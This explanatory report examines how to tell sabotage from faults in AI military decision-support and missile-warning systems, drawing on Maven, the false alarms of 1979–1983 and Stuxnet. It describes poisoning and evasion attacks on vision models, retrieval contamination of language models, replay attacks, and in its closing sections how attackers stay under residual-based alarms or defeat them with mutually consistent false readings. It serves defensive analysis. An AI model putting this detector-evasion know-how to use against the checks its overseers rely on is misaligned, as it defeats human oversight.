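# Telling Sabotaged Data from Faults in AI Warning and Decision-Support Systems, and Tracing Who Did It

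## Three questions to ask when an AI system reports something false

An AI decision-support system is software that uses machine learning to turn sensor data and reports into warnings, identifications or recommendations for a human decision-maker. Armed forces use these systems to find targets and warn of attacks. Grid operators and air and sea traffic authorities use them to watch for problems. Sometimes the output is false, and what people do in response can be hard to reverse. In 2026, for example, an intelligence report nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship.

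Anyone who suspects a false output has three questions to answer: whether the data or output is wrong (*detection*), whether the cause was a fault, a model error or manipulation (*diagnosis*), and, if it was manipulation, who carried it out and on whose behalf (*attribution*). Each question needs its own evidence, most of which lies along the path the data take from a sensor to a person.

### The Maven Smart System

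The US military's Maven Smart System (MSS) shows how long and crowded that path has become. The system came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, and its main contractor is the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that the system had 179 separate data sources in 2024 for Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. The number has risen considerably since then. The platform combines drone video, ground radar, intercepted signals, documents and synthetic aperture radar, which makes images from radar echoes. In *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, Terrill (2026) reports that defense officials also speak of about 6 million pages of text a day.

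The number of Maven users has also grown, from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon says the system helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, but neither this figure nor the user counts show how often the system is wrong. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) quotes the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, as saying the aim is a "golden thread" of data running from sensors through display to decision and action.

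Before MSS, people carried data from system to system by hand. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that staff spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using MSS matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. Moving data by hand was slow and introduced errors, but each transfer also gave someone a chance to notice that a report looked odd. *Beyond Targeting*, a Georgetown University study (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), notes that software of this kind makes double-checking easier in principle, but lists among the risks that officers may stop doing it because they assume the system "already cross-checks everything".

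### One report, from the sensor to the operator

Suppose a drone films a truck under some trees, and a few minutes later a commander's map labels that spot as a mobile missile launcher. The truck is actually carrying drainage pipes. This example is invented, but a system like Maven follows the same steps, and the error could have arisen at any of them, by accident or by design.

The drone carries a camera and a satellite-navigation receiver, which gives the camera's position. A *fault* is an unintended failure of a sensor, link, computer or procedure, such as a loose camera mount that makes the system place the truck 300 metres from where it stands. An opponent can also interfere with the equipment from outside. *Jamming* is transmitting noise so that the receiver loses a signal. A transmitter beside the road, for example, can block the navigation signals and force the drone to estimate its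 own position. *Spoofing* is sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real, such as imitation satellite signals that make the receiver place the drone in the next valley. Operators soon notice when a jammed receiver stops giving a position, although a hillside or a broken antenna can have the same effect. Spoofing is harder to notice because the receiver keeps giving positions that look ordinary.

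The drone sends the video to a ground station by radio link. A weak link drops frames, and a server that restarts may send out an hour-old recording as if it were live. An attacker can do the same thing deliberately through *replay*, which is feeding a system old, genuine readings in place of current ones. Analysts might watch yesterday's video of an empty road while a launcher drives along it today. A digital signature on each frame does not prevent this by itself, because yesterday's frames also carry valid signatures, so the receiving station has to check the time as well. *False data injection* is altering measurements on their way to the system that interprets them. An intruder at a relay station could change the coordinates attached to each frame without changing the pictures.

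The next step is data fusion, which combines readings from many sources into one object on one map. If the sources' clocks disagree by a few seconds, the system can merge two trucks into one. If one villager's report arrives by two routes, it can be mistaken for two confirmations. An opponent who wants to put a false object on the map can look for the weakest source. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that a decision-support system's sources may include social media, commercially bought data, military chat and new feeds that users connect during an operation. A December 2025 commentary on The Forge, a website of the Australian Department of Defence, names sensors, communication links and the places where forces store and label data as targets for attack, and warns that tampered data impair any channel that fuses several sources. Fusion can expose a false reading when other sources contradict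 it, but it can also hide one if the operator sees only the combined object and not the readings behind it.

A computer-vision model then searches the frames. In MSS, such models put a yellow box around a possible target, and a person reviews the label. A *model error* is a wrong output from an AI model whose input data nobody tampered with. Here the model mistakes pipes for launch tubes, perhaps because its training pictures included very few trucks carrying pipes. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead pictures of Houston would not necessarily work on pictures of Germany or Russia.

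*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, separates two kinds of manipulation aimed at the model itself by when they happen. *Evasion* happens after the model has gone into service, when someone alters an object or an input so that the model misreads it. For example, a crew might paint stripes on a launcher's canvas so that the model labels it a truck. *Data poisoning* happens earlier, when someone corrupts the training data so that the model later behaves wrongly. For example, someone might add a few hundred images of launchers to the training set, each labeled "truck" and showing a pale square on the roof. The finished model would then overlook any launcher with such a square.

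MSS also has language models. According to CSIS, they answer analysts' questions, work on documents that users upload, and can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision models. Many language-model systems use retrieval, in which a search program finds passages in a store of documents and the model writes its answer from them. *Retrieval contamination* is planting false material where a deployed system will look it up. For example, an attacker could forge a report that a missile battery is moving down the same road and put it in a folder that the software searches. The model may then describe the pipe truck as the battery's first vehicle. Language models sometimes make up facts, so the model may also invent the battery without a forged report.

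The screen can show false information even if every earlier step was correct. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how air planners keep target lists in separate spreadsheet copies that stop matching over time. If a site moves to the no-strike list and someone keeps using the old copy, the result can be civilian deaths or an attack on friendly troops. This error involves neither AI nor an enemy, but an intruder who broke into the display software could produce the same outdated list.

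The operator is the last step, and the usual failure there is *automation bias*, the habit of trusting a computer's answer more than it deserves. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect it to be worst where a system combines several steps of analysis into a single recommendation and time is short. MSS users work under similar conditions. They can pick a target that the software has detected, compare the available aircraft and order the strike in one interface. Satellite pictures that commanders once waited hours for now arrive within minutes, with the detections already marked.

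### Why one answer does not give the next

A second drone flies lower and films the pipes, which settles the question of detection by showing that the label was wrong. The loose mount, the thin training set, the painted canvas or the forged report could still be the cause, if it could make the system label a pipe truck as a launcher.

Detection works well without knowing the cause because its methods compare the data with something else. One method uses a *residual*, the difference between what a sensor reports and what a model of the physical system predicts. If the drone's reported position jumps two kilometres in a second, the residual is enormous, because no such drone flies that fast. Another is the military rule of *dual phenomenology*, which requires two sensor types that work on different physical principles to confirm a missile warning. Both methods can give an operator reason to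 distrust a reading. But a broken receiver and a spoofed one can produce the same jump, and a disagreement between radar and infrared does not even show which of the two is wrong.

To diagnose a false report, an investigator needs traces of the mechanism that produced it, such as the receiver's log of signal strength, the maintenance history, the original frames, and the exact version of the model that processed them. Without the stored frames, nobody can rerun the model to see whether it repeats the mistake. A *provenance record*, a tamper-evident log of where a piece of data came from and what was done to it, is meant to ensure that such traces are available later.

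Attribution needs evidence about people, which even a perfect diagnosis may not include. Engineers can prove from a receiver's log that a false signal came from a hilltop to the east without learning whose transmitter it was, or whether the person operating it was following orders, working for pay or acting alone. Investigators can also learn who was involved before they know what happened to the data. A security team may catch an intruder in a network and learn which intelligence service he works for, but still not know which readings he changed, or whether he changed any.

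The three answers also inform different decisions. Detection is enough for a decision to hold fire. A repair crew needs the diagnosis, because tightening a camera mount does not fix a poisoned training set. Attribution matters when a government is considering a protest, a sanction or a counterstrike. A government that goes straight from "the data are false" to "they did it" risks *inadvertent escalation*, in which an act makes a conflict more severe although the actor did not expect it to. It may retaliate for an attack when the false data came from a loose screw.

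### How much a clue is worth

Diagnosis is mostly a matter of probabilities, and Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. Take an anomaly that somebody has already detected. Let *M* stand for manipulation, *F* for an innocent cause (a fault or a model error) and *E* for a piece of evidence. In its odds form the rule is

$$\frac{P(M \mid E)}{P(F \mid E)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(F)} \times \frac{P(E \mid M)}{P(E \mid F)}$$

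Given the evidence, the odds that an anomaly came from manipulation rather than an innocent cause equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are the odds before anyone looked at the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is in hostile anomalies than in innocent ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that 2 in every 1,000 anomalies are hostile, so the prior odds are 2 to 998. An engineer finds a clue, perhaps an odd rise in signal strength just before the position jumped, that is 20 times as common in hostile anomalies as in innocent ones. The clue raises the odds to 40 to 998, which is a probability of manipulation of about 4 percent. The probability is still low because there are so many innocent anomalies that even the small share showing the clue far outnumber the hostile ones. A second clue of the same strength would raise the probability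 to about 44 percent, but only if it were independent of the first, which a second reading from the same antenna would not be.

If analysts in a crisis judge that one anomaly in ten is hostile, the prior odds are 1 to 9. The same clue raises them to 20 to 9, so the probability that the anomaly is hostile is about 69 percent.

The two cases differ only in the judgement about how often the other side interferes, and in a crisis that judgement may rest on very little evidence. If the true rate were still 2 in 1,000, the analysts would put the chance of interference at about 69 percent when it was only about 4 percent. If the rate had risen and they kept to the peacetime figure, they would miss real attacks. Bayes' rule cannot determine which prior is right, but using it requires people to state their prior, so that others can challenge it.

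The peacetime prior also has a weakness, because analysts would estimate it from past cases, and any manipulation mistaken for a fault is recorded as a fault. A low count of attacks may mean that there were few, or that the skilful ones went undetected.

### Why it pays to look like a common fault

An opponent cannot easily change the prior odds much but has considerable control over the likelihood ratio. Suppose that half of all innocent anomalies begin with a brief loss of signal, and that the opponent makes every attack begin the same way. The loss of signal is then only twice as common in attacks as in innocent anomalies. This is the highest possible ratio for a trace found in half of innocent anomalies, because the trace cannot appear in more than 100 percent of attacks. With a ratio of 2, the probability of manipulation is about 0.4 percent in the peacetime example and about 18 percent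 in the crisis. Imitating a rare fault would hide an attack far less well, because a trace that seldom appears by accident is more suspicious when it does appear.

To make false readings pass for sensor drift, an attacker has to know how that type of sensor usually fails and keep the readings within the range of ordinary drift, which limits the damage. Timing is harder to disguise. Genuine faults are not timed to events such as a convoy crossing the border, so a run of ordinary-looking faults at moments convenient to one side is evidence of sabotage even when no single fault is. Seeing such a run takes several incidents, though, and a commander with one truck on the screen has only one incident to judge from.

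### What machine learning adds to the difficulty

Sabotage can be hard to detect in a learning system because the system also makes errors on its own. Suppose a vision model labels 10,000 objects a day and gets one in a hundred wrong. It produces 100 false labels a day without any attack, and two more caused by an attacker would hardly change the count. Ordinary errors also cluster when conditions change, and errors caused by an attack may cluster too. Probasco and colleagues recall that models which had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. War changes habits at least as much, so operators should expect a burst of errors in its first days with or without sabotage. Probasco and colleagues also note that operators can sometimes, but not always, see that a model's performance has dropped.

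An AI error often leaves less to examine than a mechanical fault. An investigator can inspect a failed bearing on a bench, but a model that mistakes pipes for a launcher leaves a label and perhaps a confidence score. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that classifiers can give wrong answers with high confidence, and that tools to detect most AI failures automatically, or to warn operators when an output is more likely to be wrong, generally do not exist yet. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the alterations used in evasion attacks are often too slight for a person to see. A poisoned model can behave normally in every test that lacks its trigger, so passing those tests does not rule out poisoning. The NIST taxonomy is a catalogue of attacks and reasonably leaves out ordinary flaws such as inaccuracy, but an investigator still has to find out whether there was an attack.

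Analysts who have experience with a particular model learn its usual mistakes and can notice a strange one, but this knowledge may not apply when the model is replaced. Anthropic's Claude had powered the language functions of MSS, and Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) reported in September that the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic with OpenAI. What analysts had learned about how often the earlier model made mistakes, and what kind, probably tells them little about its successor, so they have to estimate the prior odds again.

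Better records would help with part of this. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require logs that let auditors reconstruct how a system reached its output. With a complete provenance record, an investigator could show that nobody tampered with the film of the truck between the drone and the commander's map, which would rule out replay and false data injection on the link. But the record would not reveal whether somebody had arranged the pipes to resemble launch tubes before the drone filmed them.

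## The false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Missile-warning crews had to tell false data from true long before machine learning, and they had only minutes to do it. In 1979 and 1980 US computers falsely indicated Soviet attacks, and in 1983 a Soviet satellite falsely indicated an American one. Nothing published suggests that anyone caused these alarms on purpose. Declassified memos and a Senate inquiry show, almost minute by minute, how US officers recognised the false data, and how much longer engineers took to explain it. The Soviet case is much less well documented.

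### The US system and its everyday alarms

Infrared satellites detected the heat of a burning missile motor, and radars tracked the missile. Computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, analysed these reports and sent the results to the Pentagon's command centre, its alternate in Maryland, and the command post of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

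Some data also took a second route. The satellites, and the Pave Paws radars that watched for missiles from submarines, fed all four posts directly, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the report of Hart and Goldwater's Senate inquiry (1980). The northern radars that would pick up intercontinental missiles reported only to NORAD. An intercontinental missile would land about 30 minutes after launch, and one from a submarine could arrive sooner.

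Duty officers discussed doubtful data in a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior officers, and a "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president. From January 1979 to June 1980 the officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. There were no missile attack conferences and four threat assessment conferences, one caused by an old rocket body falling out of orbit and another by a Soviet training launch. The officers therefore had good reason to expect any given alarm to be harmless. SAC's bomber crews still had to prepare for take-off on almost any warning, because a real attack would have destroyed their aircraft on the ground.

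### The exercise data of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack that included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The same warning reached all four command posts. The data came from a test scenario, so they formed a coherent picture. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes the pattern as unmistakably that of an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and missiles.

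The direct feeds contradicted the warning. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the checks in a memo to President Carter, which a White House aide forwarded (Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*). Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within 60 seconds. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars, also working normally, showed no submarine-launched missiles. Brown wrote that the officers judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data were live for three minutes and that NORAD needed eight to be confident there was no attack.

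Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board. Accounts conflict about whether the nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown wrote that they did not, while the Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that both the missile and bomber forces went on full alert. Brown's memo dates from the same month and draws on the Pentagon's own information, but it also supplied reassuring points for use with Congress, the press and allies.

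NORAD was testing attack-simulation software on its new computer system when the simulated data crossed into the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls this a distortion. After a review board had investigated for four months, the NORAD commander wrote in March 1980 that he still could not say whether the cause was human error, computer error or both (National Security Archive, 1980). NORAD later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. It was clear within days that the false data came from the simulation, but the board never fully established how they had reached the screens. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received the money.

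### The failed chip of June 1980

The next false warnings came from a routine check on the communication lines. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. In May 1980 a chip in the device that prepared these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. On 28 May SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act.

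At 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later the number rose. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, gives the new number as 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of any launch, but in less than two minutes SAC ordered its alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, and then 220 that had supposedly already landed.

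Hart and Goldwater write that the officers were convinced the data were false because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. Brown (1980) says in *False Missile Alerts* that the right people recognised the error within two to three minutes, yet the alert lasted 33 minutes. The officers knew that the data were false but not where they came from. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and never showed the false numbers, and its staff could not see what their computer was sending to everyone else.

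The precautions also continued after the doubt had been resolved. According to a fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, the president's emergency command aircraft taxied into position at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington, where the Pentagon's watch officer held it. Pacific Command's equivalent aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

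Brzezinski may have come close to waking President Carter. According to Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, Brzezinski's military assistant called at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then 2,200, and cancelled the alarm a minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates the call to 9 November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and produced numbers with many 2s.

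The search for the cause set off another alarm. Two days after the incident, the White House fact sheet still listed the cause as undetermined. Engineers put the computers back into the configuration of 3 June to try to reproduce the error, and installed software meant to catch it. On the afternoon of 6 June the error came back, the software failed to detect it, and SAC's crews started their engines again in an alert that lasted 17 minutes. Brown could then tell Carter that the false warnings all came from the same device.

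Investigators found the suspected chip within days, but in July Brown reported that engineers could not make it fail again. In August he wrote in the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980) that the physical cause was still unknown. Laboratories examined tarnish on the chip's pins and ruled it out. A Pacific Command history in the National Security Archive says that the chip "simply wore out", but the reports to Carter and the Senate do not establish this. Sabotage was unlikely because the numbers were random, and a saboteur would presumably have faked a more convincing attack. If the numbers had been plausible, investigators would have had little evidence to rule out tampering, because engineers could not make the chip fail again.

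People still disagree about how dangerous the episode was. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people caught the computer's error before anyone took an irreversible step. The GAO, the congressional audit office, testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officers might have gone further if the alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Hart and Goldwater worried instead about whether the crews could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first. Anyone able to trigger false alarms could try to confuse crews this way before a real attack.

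NORAD added stronger error checks, an alarm that sounds when a warning leaves the building, and a line-test message that no longer looks like an attack report. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered commands not to move forces on computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed them. The GAO put the cost of the repairs to the 46-cent chip, test procedures and facilities at over $16 million.

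### The Soviet satellite alarm of 26 September 1983

The usual account of the 1983 alarm comes mainly from the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, and his former commander, Yuri Votintsev, who spoke about it from the 1990s onwards. No Soviet inquiry comparable to the Senate report is public. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, the new Oko satellite system reported to a bunker south of Moscow that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable.

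Soviet satellites and long-range radars could give 15 to 30 minutes' warning of an American attack, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*. Petrov could not spend all of that time on checks, because his superiors would need most of it. His staff found no malfunction in the computers. People watching the satellite's pictures could not see a missile, but the light was poor, so this was weak evidence. The ground radars could not detect any missiles until they rose above the horizon. Within minutes Petrov reported a false alarm, and the radars later showed no missiles.

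Petrov said afterwards that he had not been certain. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the system because it had been rushed into service. His superiors had been told for years to expect the worst, and documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that from 1981 the KGB's main task was to avoid missing preparations for a nuclear strike. Three weeks before the alarm, Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner. An officer who shared his leaders' view of the danger could have read the same five signals as an attack.

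Investigators later blamed sunlight that reflected off high clouds and reached the satellite at an angle that made it look like a missile's flare. Without a published report, outsiders cannot check how long that finding took or how firm it is. Petrov also said his superiors reprimanded him for not filling in the log during the alarm, so the investigators lacked part of the record.

At NORAD, the satellites and radars were working correctly and the false warnings came from the computers, so checking the direct sensor feeds was enough to expose the error. In the Soviet case, the satellite itself misidentified real light as missile launches. Its raw data would have shown the same flashes, so only a sensor that did not depend on heat or light could have exposed the mistake.

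### What a second sensor is worth

Dual phenomenology, the rule that two different kinds of sensor must confirm a missile warning, guards against false alarms that affect only one kind. Sunlit clouds can trigger a false alarm on an infrared satellite but do not look like missiles on radar. In 1960 the Moon triggered a false alarm on a US radar in Greenland, but it would not look like a burning rocket motor to a satellite.

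Suppose that each sensor falsely reports an attack on one occasion in 1,000. If their errors are independent, the probability that both do so on the same occasion is

$$p_1 \times p_2 = 0.001 \times 0.001 = 0.000001$$

or once in a million. Now suppose that a share *c* of the first sensor's errors has a cause that also hits the second, such as a faulty clock that both rely on. The probability becomes

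$$p_1\,[\,c + (1-c)\,p_2\,]$$

When *c* is 1 percent, this is about 0.000011, or roughly 1 in 100,000. A system that faced 2,500 such occasions a year, about as many as there were display conferences in 1979 and 1980, would then produce one false agreement about every 36 years instead of one every 400 years.

At that point, making the second sensor ten times as reliable lowers the probability of a false agreement by less than a tenth, because shared causes produce almost all false agreements. Halving the shared causes lowers that probability by nearly half.

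An adversary who can write to both feeds removes their independence, because he can make them agree whenever he likes. If he succeeds on one occasion in 10,000, false agreements happen at least that often, which is 100 times the rate for two independent sensors. The operators would also be more confident than if they had seen only one report. He does not have to touch a satellite or a radar if he can reach the computer that processes both feeds. A NORAD test scenario had the same effect by accident in 1979, when one piece of software put a consistent attack on every command post's screen. Two of the three clues that revealed the faulty chip in 1980, the illogical sequence and the disagreement between posts, would not have exposed a well-made forgery. The third, the direct feeds, would have exposed it unless the forger had reached them too.

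The rule also makes the system more likely to miss a real attack. If each sensor misses one real attack in 100, a system that requires both to detect an attack will miss about two in 100. An adversary who wants to hide an attack needs to blind only one sensor.

### Whether China has this safeguard

China now has large radars and infrared satellites that could confirm each other's warnings, and is developing the ability to launch a counterstrike before incoming missiles land. Richter and Tom (2026) judge in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that China probably does not require both sensor types to agree. They base this on the work of Chinese military writers, who value speed and show strong interest in merging data from many sensors into a single verdict, often with machine learning. Once the data are merged, an operator may no longer be able to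 tell whether the radar and the satellite each saw a missile or whether one strong signal produced the result.

Richter and Tom say that nobody can judge this with high confidence. Journals show what researchers study, but a secret launch procedure might be stricter than anything in them. In 2021 a Chinese author used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated nuclear retaliation in the army's newspaper. Richter and Tom think it unlikely that China has such a system. But they found few proposals for political or procedural safeguards, and an earlier review of 904 Chinese technical papers on AI found more concern about missed attacks than about false alarms. This evidence makes it a serious possibility that the safeguard is missing, but does not establish it.

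### Machine learning in missile warning

Several Chinese analysts expect AI to reduce false alarms and give leaders more time to decide. Merging data from several sensors can cancel out noise in one of them and keep a system working when one fails. The old incidents partly support this view. Software could have rejected the 1980 display at once, since 220 missiles cannot land without first being detectable in flight, although a simple rule would have been enough. A learned model might do more against errors like the one in 1983. Researchers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied which natural sources of radiation fool infrared satellites, and a model trained on such cases could lower its confidence when the Sun, clouds and satellite are aligned in a way that can cause false alarms.

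Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, argue that the training data are the weak point. Real missile launches are rare, so developers have to add simulated ones, which depend on intelligence that may be wrong about foreign missiles. A model trained mostly on Russian and Chinese missiles could misread a new North Korean one. An adversary could also poison the training data or feed false signals to the finished system.

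The shortage is less severe for single launches than for attacks. Brown counted 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year, and sensors that watch tests and space launches collect real examples of rockets in flight. No country has ever recorded a mass nuclear attack, so a model can learn that pattern only from simulations, the same kind of data that appeared on NORAD's screens in 1979.

Falcone and colleagues also expect operators to trust such a system too much. It will correctly report "no attack" day after day, but so would a system that could never report anything else. If it gives only a verdict, without the raw data, operators lose the check that worked in 1979 and 1980.

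It is unclear from public information how much these systems already use AI. Falcone and colleagues describe machine learning as a possible part of the US modernisation programme, and the Chinese evidence consists mostly of research papers. Neither gives an error rate for a system in service.

A separate model could assess the data from each type of sensor, and people would see both results. This would keep part of the benefit without giving up the safeguard. Richter and Tom would count such a design as a sign that China does practise dual phenomenology. The two models could still share errors if the same team trained them on the same simulated attacks. At a rate of one false agreement in about 36 years, a warning center could operate for decades without learning whether its two models were independent.

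## Stuxnet and the limits of what measurements can reveal

At Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, a program later named Stuxnet interfered with the centrifuges while the control-room screens showed normal readings. To the plant's engineers, the attack looked like a series of accidents. The officers who handled the false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983 had faced the opposite problem. Outsiders eventually found Stuxnet on ordinary computers, not through the plant's measurements. Whether better analysis of those measurements could have exposed it is partly a mathematical question.

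### The looped readings at Natanz

A centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate out the lighter uranium that reactors and weapons need. At Natanz, small industrial computers called controllers operated the valves and motors and passed sensor readings to the control room. The control network was not connected to the internet. According to Communications of the ACM, Stuxnet exploited several unknown flaws in Windows and used two stolen digital certificates, and a contractor supposedly carried it into the plant on a USB stick.

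The attackers wrote at least two versions of Stuxnet. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet's Earlier Version Much More Powerful And Dangerous, New Analysis Finds* explains that the earlier one raised the pressure on the centrifuges' rotors by infecting the Siemens controllers of a protection system that manages the centrifuges' valves and pressure sensors. The later version instead sped up the rotors at intervals.

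The replay is best documented for the earlier version. According to a summary on MacSurfer, Ralph Langner, a German security consultant who analysed the code for three years, found that it recorded 21 seconds of readings and then played them back repeatedly while engineers watched the false numbers. Quotables (2018) reproduces a technical description in which the attack code sits between the controller's electrical signals and its normal program, so it can alter what passes in either direction. The attack started only under a very specific combination of plant conditions.

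A program that compared each 21 seconds of readings with the previous 21 would have found the loop, because real readings contain small random variations that never repeat exactly. A person glancing at a screen would probably not notice the repetition, and an attacker could make it harder to find by recording for longer.

Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010, according to Albright, Brannan and Walrond's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010). This model often broke, though not usually in such numbers, and the paper notes that mechanical failures and operational problems had often come up as explanations for trouble with it. Albright and colleagues wrote six months after the discovery of Stuxnet, when researchers already had the code, but they concluded only that it could have caused the breakages. Langner's *To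 Kill a Centrifuge* (2017) also calls the actual outcome unclear, because no information is available on how many controllers Stuxnet infected. Researchers can tell from the code what the attackers wanted to happen, but not which of the broken centrifuges the attack damaged.

Public accounts of what the operators believed are second-hand. In June 2012, the New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that the failures had mystified the Iranians and that the planners had expected them to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence.

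An antivirus company in Belarus identified Stuxnet in June 2010 while investigating computers in Iran that kept restarting. Langner (2013) argues that nobody would ever have discovered the stealthier early version without the later, cruder one. The claim is counterfactual, so nobody can test it. If it is right, then without the later version, the breakages the early version caused would have stayed in the plant's records as faults.

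The code gave evidence of its target, because it attacked only plants whose centrifuges were arranged in a particular way. A University of Arizona student report describes a photograph from President Ahmadinejad's April 2008 visit to Natanz, published on his own website, in which a monitor appears to show that arrangement. In 2012, Schneier on Security's *Another Piece of the Stuxnet Puzzle* called the link to Natanz conclusive.

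Evidence about the target does not identify the attacker. According to Wikipedia's *Stuxnet*, the security company Kaspersky noted in 2015 that a hacking group it called the Equation Group had used two of the same Windows flaws before Stuxnet did. Many researchers link that group to the US National Security Agency, but two groups can share, buy or independently discover the same flaw. The New York Times named the United States and Israel as the attackers, citing unnamed officials. Neither government has officially acknowledged the attack, so the case against them depends largely on what those officials told the newspaper.

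### How a residual alarm works

Operators of power grids and industrial plants routinely check their readings against one another. The usual model is

$$z = Hx + e$$

Here *x* is the true state of the system, such as the pressures in a plant or the voltages in a grid, and *z* is the list of meter readings. The measurement model *H* gives what each meter should read for any given state, and *e* is random noise. There are usually more meters than unknown quantities, so a computer can look for the state that fits all the readings best. If that estimate is $\hat{x}$, the residual is $z - H\hat{x}$, and an alarm sounds when its size exceeds a threshold *τ*:

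$$\lVert z - H\hat{x} \rVert > \tau$$

The threshold is a compromise. Suppose a sensor reports once a second and its noise follows a bell curve. If the alarm sounds at three standard deviations, noise alone will set it off about 233 times a day. At five, that drops to about once every 20 days, but a false reading can then be almost five standard deviations wrong without setting off the alarm.

An alarm can also use the history of the readings. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, compare an alarm that judges each reading separately with one that keeps a running total. For each reading the computer squares the residual and scales it, so that for one sensor the resulting deviation *d* averages 1 in normal operation. It then adds *d* to the total *S* and subtracts a fixed allowance *b*, but never lets the total fall below zero:

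$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + d_k - b)$$

Suppose the allowance is 2 and the alarm sounds when the running total passes 20. An attacker who holds the deviation at 5 would never trigger a single-reading alarm set at 9 (three standard deviations). But he adds 3 to the running total every second, so he triggers the running-total alarm after seven seconds. If he holds the deviation at 2, the total does not grow and neither alarm sounds. Murguia and Ruths calculate how far an attacker can push a system without triggering either kind of alarm. They treat attacks as "induced faults", so their alarms detect that something is wrong but are not designed to identify the cause.

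### False readings that agree with one another

An attacker who can change enough meters does not have to stay within the noise. Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in 2009 that he can shift the estimate as far as he likes if his false readings are consistent with one another. Let *c* be the error he wants the operators to believe, and suppose he adds $a = Hc$ to the readings. The computer then receives

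$$z + a = Hx + e + Hc = H(x + c) + e$$

Accurate meters would give exactly these readings if the true state were *x + c*. The best estimate therefore moves from $\hat{x}$ to $\hat{x} + c$, and the residual becomes

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

which is the same as before. Lowering the threshold does not help, because the attack has not changed the number that the alarm tests.

Three meters that measure the same pressure are enough to show the effect. Each should read *x*, so the best estimate of *x* is the average of the three readings. The size of the residual is the square root of the sum of the squared differences from that average. Suppose the alarm sounds when this size exceeds 0.5.

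| What the attacker does | Readings | Estimate | Size of residual | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.1, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.14 | No |
| Adds 3 to one meter | 13.1, 9.9, 10.0 | 11.0 | 2.57 | Yes |
| Adds 3 to two meters | 13.1, 12.9, 10.0 | 12.0 | 2.45 | Yes |
| Adds 3 to all three | 13.1, 12.9, 13.0 | 13.0 | 0.14 | No |

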